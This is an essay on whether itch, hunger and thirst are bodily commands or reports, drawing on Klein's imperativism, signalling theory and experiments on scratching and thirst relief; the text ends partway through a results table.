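# Itch, hunger, thirst and breathlessness as commands from the body

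## Reports, commands and bodily needs

Hunger, thirst, itch and breathlessness are bodily feelings that move people to eat, drink, scratch and breathe. Philosophers disagree about what such feelings convey. On the more common view, an itch is a kind of report, similar to seeing a red patch, and it is accurate if something is irritating the skin. Imperativism is the rival view that an itch is a kind of command, with content close to that of "Scratch here!", and that hunger and thirst are commands to eat and drink. The idea may go back to Descartes, but philosophers have worked it out in detail only since about 2007, and mostly as a theory of pain.

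### What the body regulates, and how

A human body stays alive only while its water content, temperature, blood sugar and many other quantities stay within certain limits. Homeostasis is the process that keeps them there. Kononova (2025) points out in *The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives* that a lack of water can kill in a few days and a lack of oxygen in a few minutes. Most homeostatic regulation goes unnoticed. The body releases hormones, speeds up or slows the heart and turns stored fat into energy, and nobody could take over these processes deliberately.

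The body cannot meet some needs automatically. When short of water, it can save what it has, for instance by making less saliva, but to get more, the animal has to find water and drink it. This requires moving, seeing and remembering where water is, and it competes with everything else the animal might be doing. The need therefore has to influence what the animal chooses to do, and it does so through feelings such as thirst. Automatic and deliberate responses often occur together. For example, a chilled person shivers, but also feels cold and fetches a sweater.

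Interoception is the nervous system's sensing of the body's internal condition. Until two or three decades ago, the word covered only the sensing of internal organs, which would have excluded itch. The neuroanatomist A. D. Craig did much to broaden the definition. Kononova recounts that signals for itch, pain and temperature travel from the skin to the brain by a different pathway from the signals for fine touch. They reach the insular cortex, which also receives signals from the internal organs. Many researchers now count any sensing that helps regulate the body as interoception, wherever the receptors are. Itch qualifies because the skin is an organ too and damage to it can be fatal.

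Many interoceptive feelings carry no urge to act. Someone who notices their heart racing may turn down another coffee, but only because they also want to stay healthy. Thirst, by contrast, moves a person to drink without any such additional wish. Kononova uses the term "homeostatic drives" for bodily feelings that are normally pleasant or unpleasant and that push towards a particular type of act. The philosopher Colin Klein, whose theory is the main subject here, calls much the same group "homeostatic sensations".

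### Two kinds of content

Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, explain the basic distinction with a pair of sentences:

- The door is closed.
- Close the door!

The sentence "The door is closed" has indicative content, which means it describes how things are and is true or false. The command "Close the door" has imperative content. It is satisfied if the person addressed closes the door, but it can't be true or false. Many philosophers apply the same distinction to states of mind. A visual experience of a red ball has indicative content, since there may or may not be a red ball there. An intention to lift one's right arm looks more like an imperative, which is satisfied if the arm goes up.

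Commands can still mislead, and people can still learn from them. In the blog post *Imperativism*, Klein observes that "Shut the door!" presupposes that there is a door but does not state it, so in a room with no door the order is misleading but not false. He says the same of pain in a missing limb. Someone asked to open a window can also work out that it is closed, although the request was not meant to inform them of this. Imperativists rely heavily on this second observation, because a thirsty person does have good evidence that their body is short of water. Klein says they infer this from the thirst, much as one infers from the request that the window is closed.

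There are three ways to understand any homeostatic sensation. According to indicativism, it reports a bodily condition. According to pure imperativism, it has only imperative content. The third view is that it both reports a condition and directs a response to it, which makes it what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation.

### Descartes, Armstrong and Hall

In *Cartesian Imperativism*, Gottlieb and Parvizian (2017) argue that Descartes was already an imperativist about pain, hunger and thirst. In the Sixth Meditation he asks why "that curious tugging in the stomach which I call hunger" should tell him to eat, or a dry throat tell him to drink. The Latin verb for "tell" here is *admonere*, which means to warn, advise or admonish. Descartes uses other words, such as *repraesentare*, when he discusses how ideas represent things.

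The vocabulary alone would be weak evidence, and Gottlieb and Parvizian rely more on how the reading fits the rest of Descartes's system. Descartes held that God gave human beings the best possible set of sensations for keeping them healthy. He also held that matter has only geometrical properties such as size, shape and location. Together, these commitments make it hard to read thirst as a report. If thirst represents dehydration, as the Descartes scholar Alison Simmons once proposed, it attributes to the body a property that Cartesian matter cannot have. If sensations represent only geometrical properties, and those confusedly, as Raffaella De Rosa holds, it is hard to see why thirst should get anybody to drink. The command "Drink!" avoids both problems because it is useful without attributing any property to anything.

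The reading is ingenious, but not all of the text supports it. Descartes also writes of thirst that the most useful thing for us to know is "that we need drink in order to stay healthy". Something we can know is a truth, so this sounds more like a report than an order. Gottlieb and Parvizian concede that their interpretation is somewhat speculative. They prefer the pure version, on which these sensations only command, but leave open that Descartes took them to describe as well.

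D. M. Armstrong came close to the idea in 1962 when he explained these sensations in terms of desire. As Kononova sets out his account, to have an itch is to feel a disturbance somewhere in the body, to dislike that feeling, and to have an impulse to get rid of the disturbance by rubbing or scratching. He treated hunger and thirst differently, as simply desires for food and drink, and considered the stomach pangs or dry mouth that come with them incidental. Hunger can come with a hollow stomach on one occasion and lightheadedness on another, so it can't be identified with any single sensation. Kononova objects that hunger cannot just be the desire to eat, because people often want to eat when they aren't hungry, to pass the time or to avoid offending the cook.

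A desire differs from a command in what satisfies it. Someone who wants the music turned down gets what they want whoever turns it down, but a son who bribes his sister to mow the lawn after a parent orders him to do it has not obeyed. Gottlieb and Parvizian take this contrast from Klein, and it matters for bodily feelings. If thirst is a desire for the body to have water, a hospital drip satisfies it. If thirst is the command "Drink!", a drip may remove the reason for the command without anyone having carried it out.

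The current debate began when Klein, Richard Hall and Manolo Martínez independently reached similar ideas around the same time. Hall argued in a 2008 paper that an itch has imperative content. Hall and Martínez allowed that such feelings might also have some indicative content.

### Klein's general claim

Klein went further in a 2015 book, *What the Body Commands*. Most of it concerns pain, which he takes to be a command to protect some part of the body, but he places pain in a larger family of commands that the body gives to the person. Bain (2017), in a review of the book, lists the other members as hunger, thirst, itch, the felt urges to breathe and to urinate, and even the urge to smoke. According to Klein, hunger has the content "Eat!" and thirst the content "Drink!", and neither has any indicative content.

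Klein gives the commands some structure, because a bare "Eat!" seems too crude to capture how varied these feelings are. Klein's schema for pain is "Keep B from E (with priority P)!", where B is a body part, E a type of action and P a ranking. The ache of a sprained ankle, for example, is a command to keep the ankle from bearing weight. The ranking accounts for intensity, so a worse pain is a more urgent command. Parts of this schema can also be applied to other homeostatic sensations. Severe thirst ranks high and a faint itch ranks low. An itch also needs a value for B, the place to scratch, but hunger and thirst have no bodily location on Klein's account.

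Commands can serve a body better than reflexes because they are more flexible. A reflex is quick and needs no thought, but it is rigid, and many needs, such as getting to water, can't be met by a fixed movement. Being able to wait is also useful. Someone both hungry and thirsty can drink now and eat later, and a person with a full bladder can sit through the end of a film. Homeostatic sensations allow such delays. As Bain summarises Klein, they leave a person free to decide when to meet the demand and, within a small range, how, but not whether to act or broadly what to do. Full-blown desires have no such limits, so Klein places these sensations between reflexes and desires.

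Whether a report or a command is more useful depends on how much the right response varies. When a person sees something large and brown, the best response depends on what else they know, since it may be a grizzly bear or a friendly Labrador. A visual system that tied "brown" to one response would be dangerous, so vision works better if it represents what is there and leaves the response open. Gottlieb and Parvizian repeat this argument from Klein's 2007 paper and extend its other half from pain to hunger and thirst, where the right response hardly varies. A hungry body needs food in almost any circumstances, so a feeling that left the response open would only allow mistakes. Bain's review gives an everyday example from the book, in which two people are moving furniture, something goes wrong, and "Drop your end!" is more useful than an explanation.

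This is a good case for a tight link between feeling and action, but less clearly one for imperative content. Natural selection might have produced the same link by pairing a report ("water is low") with a standing desire to correct the problem, and the behaviour could look the same. A command moves only someone disposed to obey it, so Klein must also explain obedience. The argument still lacks an independent test of whether a given state is a report or a command.

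### The argument from signalling

Klein and Martínez take their test from signalling theory, which the philosopher David Lewis began in 1969 and Brian Skyrms later extended to evolution and learning. In the basic model, a sender has a rule pairing states of the world with signs, and a receiver has a rule pairing signs with acts. How well they do depends on which act the receiver performs in each state (*Communication and Representation*, 2020). Senders and receivers are usually separate organisms, but *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* (Martínez and Klein, 2016) places both inside one body. One mechanism responds to the body's condition, another selects behaviour, and the feeling is the signal between them.

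In the simplest signalling games, each state has one sign and each sign has one act, so a sign could mean either "it is raining" or "take an umbrella". *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* says that Lewis had already noticed this, and it treats the signals that evolve in such games as hybrids of assertion and directive.

When a signal could be read as either a report or a command, Martínez and Klein propose treating it as indicative if the responses to it vary more than its causes, and as imperative if its causes vary more. The sound of rain is indicative because it has a fairly uniform cause, but people respond to it by taking an umbrella, bringing in the washing or staying in bed. An itch is imperative because insects, plants and skin conditions can all set one off, and these causes share little except that scratching is the fitting response.

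Suppose that half the time nothing is irritating a patch of skin, and the other half one of four equally likely irritants is present. The patch itches whenever any of the four is present, and scratching is then the best thing to do.

| On the skin | Probability | Itch? | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | No | Leave it alone |
| A louse | 1/8 | Yes | Scratch |
| A mite | 1/8 | Yes | Scratch |
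| A plant hair | 1/8 | Yes | Scratch |
| A burr | 1/8 | Yes | Scratch |

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, one bit being the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An outcome with probability *p* contributes log₂(1/*p*) bits, weighted by how often it happens. For the cause this gives

½ × 1 + 4 × (⅛ × 3) = 2 bits.

Before the signal arrives, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the best act, since scratching and not scratching are equally likely to be right. If there is no itch, there is no irritant, and no uncertainty about the cause remains. If there is an itch, four equally likely irritants remain, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. On average, the signal therefore leaves 1 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty about the cause, but it removes all the uncertainty about the act. This seems to be the asymmetry that imperativists have in mind.

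However, the itch in the example has both imperative and indicative content under the most recent statement of the principle, by Martínez and Barlassina. They say that a state has imperative and not indicative content if it is *more informative* about behaviour than about the world. If it is equally informative about both, it is a pushmi-pullyu, with both kinds of content. They measure informativeness by mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another, an amount rather than a share. By that measure, the itch carries 1 bit about the cause and 1 bit about the act.

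Adding more irritants does not make the itch imperative on this measure. With 64 of them, at a probability of 1/128 each, the uncertainty about the cause rises to 4 bits and the share that the itch removes falls to a quarter, but the itch still carries 1 bit about the cause. In general, if a signal's causes fix exactly when it occurs, it cannot carry more bits about anything else than it carries about them. A signal with varied causes can therefore count as imperative only if the measure compares shares of uncertainty instead of amounts, or if the causes do not fully determine when the signal occurs.

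Real feelings do not always match their causes. In a modified version of the example, an irritant produces an itch only three times in four, skin with nothing on it itches a quarter of the time, and the person scratches whenever they itch. The itch now carries about 0.19 bits about what is on the skin and still a full bit about what the person will do. This asymmetry comes from the noise in the link between irritant and itch, and the number of irritants does not affect it.

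Martínez and Barlassina's evidence is of this looser sort. Their subject is valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling. Their main evidence is a 1976 study by Mower, which found that how pleasant people find warm and cold stimuli depends on the state of their bodies. Something cold is pleasant to an overheated person and unpleasant to a chilled one. Knowing only that a stimulus feels pleasant, one can tell almost nothing about how warm it or the person is, but a good deal about whether the person will seek more of it.

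Martínez and Barlassina anticipate that a defender of reports might reply that the feeling is about the combination, and reports that *this* stimulus is good for *this* body. They answer that "cold outside and hot inside, or hot outside and cold inside" is just a list of unlike conditions, and that minds do not represent lists. They may be right about that, but "tends to bring body temperature back to normal" covers the same cases and does not sound like a list.

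Under Martínez and Barlassina's second test, a state is indicative if it arises nearer to the intake of sensory information and imperative if it arises nearer to the production of behaviour. Thermal pleasantness is nearer to behaviour, because it arises only after the brain has combined information about the skin with information about the rest of the body, losing much of the detail in the process. They offer both tests as fallible evidence about a state's content, not as definitions of it.

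Even if both tests support their view, the command they arrive at is less specific than Klein's. It is "Less of this!" for anything unpleasant and "More of this!" for anything pleasant, which leaves open how to comply, whereas "Drink!" names a type of act. To get from the general command to a specific one, an imperativist has to examine each feeling separately and find out how varied its causes are and whether it moves people to do one thing.

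## Itch: the command to scratch

Itch fits imperativism better than any other homeostatic sensation. It has many different causes, but the right response is nearly always the same, which is the pattern that the signalling argument relies on. It is also hard to say what an itch is without mentioning scratching. Doctors in the nineteenth century usually defined itching as an irritation of the skin that produces an inclination to scratch. In *The Sensation of Itching* (1890), a New York professor of dermatology complained that this definition was circular: "We itch to scratch and scratch because we itch." Scientists still use much the same definition.

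### Hall's argument

Richard Hall treated the circle as a clue. People don't have to learn that scratching is what to do about an itch, the way they have to learn, for instance, that a cold drink soothes a sore throat. The connection between itching and scratching seems conceptual. Bain (2011), in *The Imperative View of Pain*, calls it a priori, meaning that one can know it without gathering evidence.

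Hall proposed that the content of an itch is "Scratch!" On this view, an itch specifies scratching just as an order to close the door specifies closing the door, so the theory needs no unexplained feel in addition to the content. If an itch were only a report, its connection to scratching would be puzzling. Seeing a large cube does not make any particular act appropriate, and a person who walks round it does so because they also want something. Scratching would likewise depend on a further wish to be rid of whatever the itch reported. Treating an itch as a bare feel with no content doesn't explain the connection either, since nothing about such a feel would make scratching more fitting than any other act.

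Philosophy Now's *Where Is My Itch* defends the opposite view, that itches are not about anything. It argues that people can itch without any idea of the cause, so an itch from a mosquito bite can't be about the mosquito. This has some force against the idea that itches report insects, but not against Hall's view, because a person can receive an order without learning the reason for it.

People often itch and would rather not scratch, for example when they know that the rash comes from poison ivy. Hall explains this by distinguishing a sensory urge, which is part of the itch and persists whatever the person thinks about it, from a considered desire, which takes account of everything else they know and care about. Similarly, the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Irvin (2008), in *Scratching an Itch*, recounts how the writer Elizabeth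 Gilbert decided to stop reacting to mosquitoes while meditating in India. Her meditation deepened, though the bites left small red welts. On Hall's account, Gilbert could have kept receiving the command to scratch all evening while disobeying it.

Treating an itch as a command can also explain where it is. The physical events behind an itch on the leg take place partly in the skin and partly in the brain, so it isn't obvious why the person should feel it in the leg. If the itch's content is "Scratch here!", the itch is located wherever "here" refers to. According to Irvin, about one person in five sometimes itches in one part of the body after something has touched a quite different part. It seems acceptable to me to describe such an itch either as a false report or as a command that only sends the hand to the wrong place.

 

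The variety of itches is harder for imperativism to explain. Irvin lists itches that tickle, prickle, feel creepy-crawly or have an ache in them, and "Scratch here!" doesn't capture these differences, even when ranked by urgency. An imperativist could say that the commands call for different kinds of scratching, and Irvin observes that some itches call for a soothing rub with the flat of a finger and others for a rough scratch that seems to dig the itch out. But it would be surprising if every difference in how itches feel matched a difference in how to scratch them.

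Bain raises a more basic difficulty about pain that applies equally to itch. Some philosophers think that people can see a gap as jumpable. On this view, an experience can describe the world in terms of possible actions, so an itch might report that a patch of skin needs scratching. That would explain the conceptual link as well as a command does, since scratching is part of the content either way. Hall could reply that such a report leaves out the urge. Bain answers that commands leave it out too, since a parent whose five-year-old orders them to bed without dinner receives a command but feels no urge to obey. Hall's argument therefore gives good grounds for thinking that an itch's content involves scratching, but weaker grounds for thinking that this content is imperative.

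### Why scratching ends an itch and rest does not end a pain

The philosopher Maura Tumulty used imperativism's good fit with itch to object to Klein's theory of pain. Scratching an itch makes it disappear, but resting a broken ankle, as the pain supposedly commands, doesn't stop the throbbing. If both feelings are commands, it is odd that obeying gets rid of only one of them.

Klein replied that commands can remain in force while people obey them. Bain's example is "Keep an eye out for wolves!", which a shepherd does not finish obeying by looking up once, whereas "Shut the door!" is over as soon as the door is shut. The ankle's command lasts because the ankle needs protection until it heals, while a scratch can deal with a louse in a second. In *Imperativism*, Klein adds that when people obey a pain, the underlying problem normally resolves, though this may take time.

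This answers the objection as Tumulty put it, since ordinary language contains both sorts of command. But both sides assume that an itch goes away because the person has obeyed the command, and experiments on scratching make that doubtful.

### What scratching does to an itch

When a mosquito bites, immune cells in the skin release histamine, which stimulates nearby nerve endings. Those nerves activate neurons in the spinal cord, which pass the signal to the brain, as *The Spino-Parabrachial Pathway for Itch* describes. Other itches don't depend on histamine. Antihistamines do little for most chronic itch, which *Soluble mediators in the function of the epidermal-immune-neuro unit in the skin* cites as a sign that other mechanisms are involved. Bacteria can also cause itching. Harvard Gazette's *Researchers identify what's behind that urge to scratch* (2023) reports that mice began to itch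 after their skin was exposed to *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections.

Akiyama, Carstens and Carstens (2011), in *Transmitters and Pathways Mediating Inhibition of Spinal Itch-Signaling Neurons by Scratching*, studied how scratching relieves itch. They dried out the hind paws of mice with solvents for 10 to 12 days, which produces a lasting itch. They then anaesthetised the mice and recorded from single neurons in the spinal cord. These neurons fired about 7.5 times a second, compared with 1.1 in mice with normal skin. When the researchers scratched the paw for a minute with a bristle about the size of a mouse's toenail, firing across 61 neurons fell to 44% of its earlier rate, then rebounded quickly when the scratching stopped. Gentle brushing made no significant difference, but pinching and painful heat reduced the firing.

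Part of this effect arises in the spinal cord. When the researchers blocked glycine, a chemical that neurons use to inhibit one another, scratching reduced firing by only 6% instead of 40%. The brain also contributes, since scratching had a much weaker effect after they cut the upper spinal cord.

Scratching quietened itch neurons even in anaesthetised mice, which could not have been obeying a command to scratch. Painful heat applied to the paw quietened them too. A strong enough stimulus apparently suppresses the signal, even when the animal does not scratch itself.

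Papoiu, Nattkemper and colleagues (2013), in *Brain’s Reward Circuits Mediate Itch Relief*, found something similar in people. They made volunteers' right forearms itch during brain scans. In some scans the volunteers scratched the itch with their left hand, and in others an experimenter did it for them. The volunteers rated itch and pleasure, with these average results:

| | Scratching oneself | Being scratched |
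|---|---|---|
| Itch before scratching (0–10) | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Itch after scratching | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Pleasure when the skin itched | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Pleasure when it did not itch | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Being scratched by the experimenter brought nearly as much relief as scratching oneself. That looks more like a satisfied desire than an obeyed command, since someone else did the scratching. An imperativist can reply that the experimenter removed the command without anyone obeying it, much as a drip might remove thirst. This reply is consistent, but if commands to scratch can lapse without obedience, the fact that scratching ends an itch is not much evidence that the itch was a command to scratch.

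Conversely, an animal can make the right movements and go on itching. Inokuchi-Sakata, Narita and colleagues (2024), in *Region-specific activation in the accumbens nucleus by itch with modified scratch efficacy*, injected histamine into the necks of mice and clipped the hind nails of some of them. Over the next 45 minutes, the mice with clipped nails scratched more often than the others, and in longer bouts. The two groups had scratched equally often before the injection, so the clipping alone did not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the mice were making up for less effective scratches. If so, the command must be for scratching that has some effect on the skin, or perhaps simply for relief, and not just for moving the claws back and forth.

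A separate signal may also stop the scratching. Popular Science's *How your body knows when to stop scratching* describes work by Roberta Gualdani's team on TRPV4, a protein in some sensory neurons. In a mouse model of eczema, mice without TRPV4 in these neurons scratched less often, but each bout lasted much longer. The team concludes that the protein helps trigger feedback that ends a bout. Imperativists could read this feedback as a second command, "Stop!", but it could equally be a report that the skin has had enough scratching.

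### The pleasure and the urge

The command "Scratch!" does not imply that scratching should be pleasant, since people obey many orders without enjoying it. Relief from an unpleasant itch accounts for some of the pleasure, and Papoiu and colleagues found that scratching was more pleasant when the skin itched. But their volunteers also got some pleasure from scratching skin that did not itch, and the brain areas whose activity tracked pleasure overlapped only partly with those that tracked relief. The pleasure therefore seems to need its own explanation. One possible explanation is the command "More of this!", which Martínez and Barlassina find in every pleasant feeling. It would give people a reason to keep scratching after the itch has faded.

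A pure imperativist must also hold that the itch and the urge to scratch are the same thing. If the brain first produced a neutral sensation and then added an urge, a mixed theory like Hall's, with both a report and a command, would be more natural. *Supraspinal Circuit Mechanisms Underlying Itch Processing* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of such a division of labour. In human brain scans, sensory areas respond to features of the itch, movement-related areas are involved in the urge, and other regions contribute to how unpleasant the itch is or how rewarding scratching is. In mice, some neurons in the sensory cortex respond to itch but not pain, and become active before scratching begins.

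Other results suggest a closer connection between the sensation of itch and its unpleasantness. *Cellular, circuit and transcriptional framework for modulation of itch* describes a group of neurons in the mouse amygdala, a region involved in emotion, that are both necessary and sufficient for itch and for the aversion that accompanies it. One would expect the same cells to serve both purposes if the sensation and its unpleasantness were hard to separate.

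Studies of mice offer limited evidence here, because researchers usually infer itch from scratching. A treatment that stops a mouse scratching may have removed the itch, the urge to scratch or just the ability to scratch. The best evidence against the pure theory would be a person who felt an ordinary itch but had no urge to scratch it. A possible parallel is pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which, as Bain recounts, people say that a pinprick hurts but smile at it and show no urge to pull away.

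### When scratching makes things worse

Scratching damages skin, yet animals evolved a strong urge to do it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scratching promotes allergic inflammation and host defense via neurogenic mast cell activation*, looked for both harms and benefits of scratching. They applied itch-inducing allergens to the ears of mice. Some mice could scratch freely, some wore collars that prevented scratching, and some lacked a type of itch-sensing neuron. The ears of the mice that scratched swelled and filled with inflammatory immune cells. Inflammation was much milder in the other two groups.

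In the experiments, scratching increased inflammation by activating pain-sensing neurons, which release a chemical called substance P. Substance P activates mast cells, immune cells that the allergen has already activated by another route, and the two routes together produce more inflammation than the allergen does alone. *Scratching that Itch* (Liu, 2025) adds that when the researchers activated the pain-sensing neurons directly, collared mice developed the inflammation without scratching. One of the allergens, however, caused inflammation whether or not the mice could itch or scratch.

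The benefit of scratching was protection against infection, because it reduced the amount of *Staphylococcus aureus* on the skin. The senior author, Daniel Kaplan, says in the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Why You Shouldn’t Scratch an Itchy Rash* that the damage probably outweighs this benefit when itching is chronic. The study covered only short-term scratching, so it does not show when the damage begins to outweigh the benefit.

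In chronic itch, obeying the supposed command to scratch tends to prolong the itch, because scratching inflames the skin and inflamed skin itches more. Some patients have no detectable skin problem, and Discover's *Dr Itch Q and A With Anne Louise Oaklander* mentions one who scratched through the skull to the brain.

These cases show that the urge to scratch can be useless or dangerous, but they don't show that its content is anything other than "Scratch!", just as a bad order to march into a swamp is still an order. Klein makes a similar point about pain in *Imperativism*: evolved systems are messy, and their failures don't show that they aren't useful overall. Indicativists can also accommodate chronic itch, by saying that it falsely represents an irritant or correctly represents inflammation. Chronic itch does undermine the contrast between itch and pain that Tumulty began with, because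 a patient with eczema can scratch all night and still itch in the morning, just as someone can rest an ankle that goes on hurting.

### Itches caught from other people

People can start to itch without anything touching their skin. In *Contagious itch*, an audience scratched more during a lecture on itching, illustrated with insects and scratch marks, than during one on relaxation. *Environmental influences on induction of itching and scratching using immersive virtual reality* later compared three virtual-reality videos in an experiment with 60 people. Participants scratched about 5 times on average during a video designed to induce contagious itch, 3 times during one about insects and 2.5 times during a control. The difference between the insect and control videos was too small to count as an effect.

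When nothing is irritating the skin, an itch is false if it reports an irritation, but merely unnecessary if it is a command to scratch. Both theories can allow for such itches, because people also have visual illusions and receive pointless orders. A system that responds to signs of nearby parasites might even work better if it produces a few false alarms, since an unnecessary scratch does little harm.

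In *Contagious scratching*, Ward, Burckhardt and Holle (2013) analysed recordings of people watching 20-second clips of someone scratching an arm or the upper chest. The viewers scratched too, but mostly their own faces and hair, and they used either hand, regardless of which hand they had seen. So they were not simply copying a movement, and if they received a command, it was not the same one that the person in the clip seemed to be obeying. Ward and colleagues think the feeling of itchiness is what spreads. This fits Hall's account reasonably well, because each viewer's itch could be a new command to scratch "here", wherever that viewer itches.

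People who watch someone else scratch sometimes scratch without reporting an itch. In *Contagious itch can be induced in humans but not in rodents*, ten people watched a man scratching for ten minutes. Nine of them scratched, including some who did not describe their feeling as itching, while one woman felt itchy and did not scratch. Her case is easy to explain as a command that she disobeyed. Scratching without an itch is also compatible with imperativism, which allows scratching to have other causes. People also touch their faces when they are anxious or concentrating, and they may scratch for the same reasons.

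## Thirst: relief before the water arrives

A thirsty person who drinks a few glasses of water usually stops being thirsty within minutes, before most of the water has passed from the gut into the blood. On the face of it, this favours imperativism, the view that thirst is the command "Drink!", because thirst ends at about the time the person has obeyed. If thirst instead reported a shortage of water, it would be ending while the blood was still short of it.

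### How the brain detects a lack of water

Sweating removes more water than salt, so the blood becomes saltier. Bleeding reduces blood volume without making the blood saltier. Either change can cause thirst. The neurons that respond to these changes lie in three small, connected areas in the front wall of the third ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity in the middle of the brain. *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement* (Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2017) explains that two of the areas, the subfornical organ and the OVLT (organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis), sit outside the barrier that separates most of the brain from the blood. Their neurons can therefore monitor the blood directly. The third area, the median preoptic nucleus, combines their signals and passes them on to other parts of the brain.

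Activity in these areas raises blood pressure, makes the animal thirsty and sometimes hungry for salt, and releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to water. When blood volume falls, the body produces another hormone, angiotensin II. Silencing neurons in the median preoptic nucleus roughly halved how much rats drank in response to angiotensin II, according to *Selectively Inhibiting the Median Preoptic Nucleus Attenuates Angiotensin II and Hyperosmotic-Induced Drinking*.

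Thirst therefore partly fits the pattern that imperativists point to in itch, where different causes have a single fitting response. The pattern is much weaker in thirst, though, because salty blood and low blood volume are both ways of being short of fluid, and an indicativist can say that thirst reports this shortage. A common description is harder to find for causes of itch such as lice, plant hairs and bacteria.

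### Switching thirst on with light

Leib and colleagues put a light-sensitive protein into the thirst neurons of mice, so that light shone through a fibre in the brain would activate them. Mice that did not need water drank heavily when the light came on, and they chose plain water over salt water. When the light activated neurons in the OVLT or the median preoptic nucleus, the mice also pressed a lever three times for each drop, so the light was not just making them lick.

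In another experiment, pressing the lever paused the light but brought no water. Mice learned to press it whichever of the three areas the light activated. They pressed about 850 times on average to stop activity in the median preoptic nucleus, compared with 169 times for the subfornical organ and 134 for the OVLT. This is negative reinforcement, or learning to do something because it ends or reduces an unpleasant state. Betley and colleagues had already found that activity in the subfornical organ is unpleasant for mice, but had not shown that mice would work to stop it.

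Leib and colleagues mention a second team that reached the same conclusion while their own paper was in review. That team labelled the neurons active in mice after 48 hours without water, then used light to reactivate the same cells when the mice were no longer thirsty. The mice drank while the light was on and stopped when it went off, and they drank more when it flashed faster. They also pressed a lever throughout a half-hour session to get 20-second breaks from the light. Silencing the neurons made thirsty mice drink less.

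The lever-pressing is hard to explain if thirst is only the command "Drink!". A mouse that presses a lever to pause the light has not drunk anything, so it cannot be obeying that command. It is acting to get rid of the state it is in, which fits better with "Less of this!", the command that Martínez and Barlassina find in every unpleasant feeling. But as Kononova notes, Klein does not treat unpleasantness as an intrinsic part of homeostatic sensations, so he can reply that thirst could be a command to drink that is also unpleasant to receive. The mouse would then be escaping the command without obeying it, as people do when they mute their phones to avoid a nagging relative.

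One of Leib and colleagues' results gives this answer some support. Neurons in the median preoptic nucleus send branches to several parts of the brain. Activating the branches that end in two regions of the hypothalamus made mice drink and avoid the place where it happened. Activating the branches that end in part of the thalamus made them drink without avoiding the place. The push to drink may therefore be separable from the unpleasantness. But the evidence is thin, because none of these pathways was unpleasant enough on its own to make mice press a lever, so the researchers may have missed a weak effect in the thalamus. The drinking also doesn't show that the mice felt thirsty when the thalamic branches were activated.

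### Ten men and a salt drip

The best-known human experiment on early relief is by Denton, Shade and colleagues (1999), in *Neuroimaging of genesis and satiation of thirst and an interoceptor-driven theory*. They made ten men thirsty by running a 0.51 molar salt solution, nearly as salty as seawater, into a vein. They scanned the men's brains as thirst developed and again after the men wetted their mouths. Then they let the men drink as much as they wanted and scanned them 3, 14, 45 and 60 minutes later.

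The men had not lost any water, and the drip had added some. If thirst reports that the body has lost water, their thirst was a false report. An indicativist would do better to say that thirst reports that the body has too little water *for the amount of salt in it*, which was true of these men.

Denton, McKinley and colleagues (2008) report in *The role of primordial emotions in the evolutionary origin of consciousness* that the men first took water through a glass straw, rinsed their mouths and spat it out, which reduced their thirst ratings by 33%. They then drank, and by the scan three minutes later their ratings had fallen to where they had been before the drip. The salt concentration of the blood changes little in the first five to ten minutes after drinking, so the men's blood was still about as salty as when they were thirstiest.

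The scans showed a similar sequence. At the height of thirst, 13 brain areas were more active than before and 9 were less active. One patch of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, stayed active after the men rinsed their mouths but was no longer active three minutes after they drank. Denton and colleagues suggest that activity there may be part of what makes thirst conscious. This idea is part of Denton's wider theory of how consciousness evolved.

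Early relief lets a herbivore leave a water hole before a predator turns up. The animal can replace a water loss of 2 to 5% of its body weight in two to five minutes, but if it stayed thirsty until its blood recovered, it would have to linger there and would probably drink far too much.

Denton and colleagues left open how the brain does this. The neurons in the wall of the third ventricle might keep signalling that the blood is salty while some other mechanism stops the cortex from responding, or something might quieten the signal at its source. Recordings from mice support the second possibility. Leib and colleagues summarise a 2016 study from their own laboratory, led by Christopher Zimmerman, which found that thirst neurons in the subfornical organ become less active with each lick of water. Drinking stops when their activity returns to normal.

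The second team found much the same in the median preoptic nucleus. When thirsty mice could drink freely, activity there fell within about a minute. It fell more slowly when they had to press a lever for each drop, and more slowly still when each drop took six presses. It did not fall at all when they licked an empty bottle, just as scratching with clipped nails apparently did little for the itchy mice. The neurons therefore seem to track how much water the animal has drunk, most of which has yet to reach the blood. If thirst is a command, it is therefore a command to take in water rather than just to make drinking movements.

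### An obeyed command or a forecast?

An imperativist can explain early relief simply, since the command "Drink!" lapses once the person has drunk. Later changes in the blood are irrelevant because the command concerns only drinking.

Kononova defends the view that thirst is a report by treating early relief as a forecast. The brain's thirst centres receive signals from the mouth and throat as well as from the blood, so they have evidence that water is coming. Kononova also cites work by Zimmerman and colleagues showing that eating triggers thirst before the meal has dehydrated the animal. Obedience cannot explain this early onset, since there is not yet a command to obey. A brain that predicts its water balance would produce both early thirst and early relief.

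Kononova suggests that thirst may represent a future state of the body. It would then represent something like "You are going to be short of water", which usually stops being true once a person has drunk enough. The drawback is that this makes thirst less like seeing a red ball and more like a weather forecast. It still seems better than what Kononova says elsewhere, which is that thirst represents dehydration and that the brain has several sources of information about it, so it can register that the body is rehydrated before the blood changes. Three minutes after drinking, the blood is not yet rehydrated, and a brain that registered otherwise would be wrong nearly every time anyone had a drink.

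An experiment that separates drinking from receiving water might distinguish obedience from forecasting. *Regulation of fluid intake in dehydrated humans* (1997) describes one. Six adults each completed three sessions of exercise, lasting two hours at 38 °C, and lost about 29 millilitres of water per kilogram of body weight each time. After one session they drank normally, after another they received water through a tube into the stomach, and after the other they drank while a tube drew the water back out. The table shows the results alongside those from the men with the salt drip.

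| People | What they did | Water in the mouth? | Water left in the stomach? | Thirst soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten men after a salt drip | Rinsed and spat | Yes | No | Down by a third |
| Ten men after a salt drip | Drank freely | Yes | Yes | Gone by 3 minutes |
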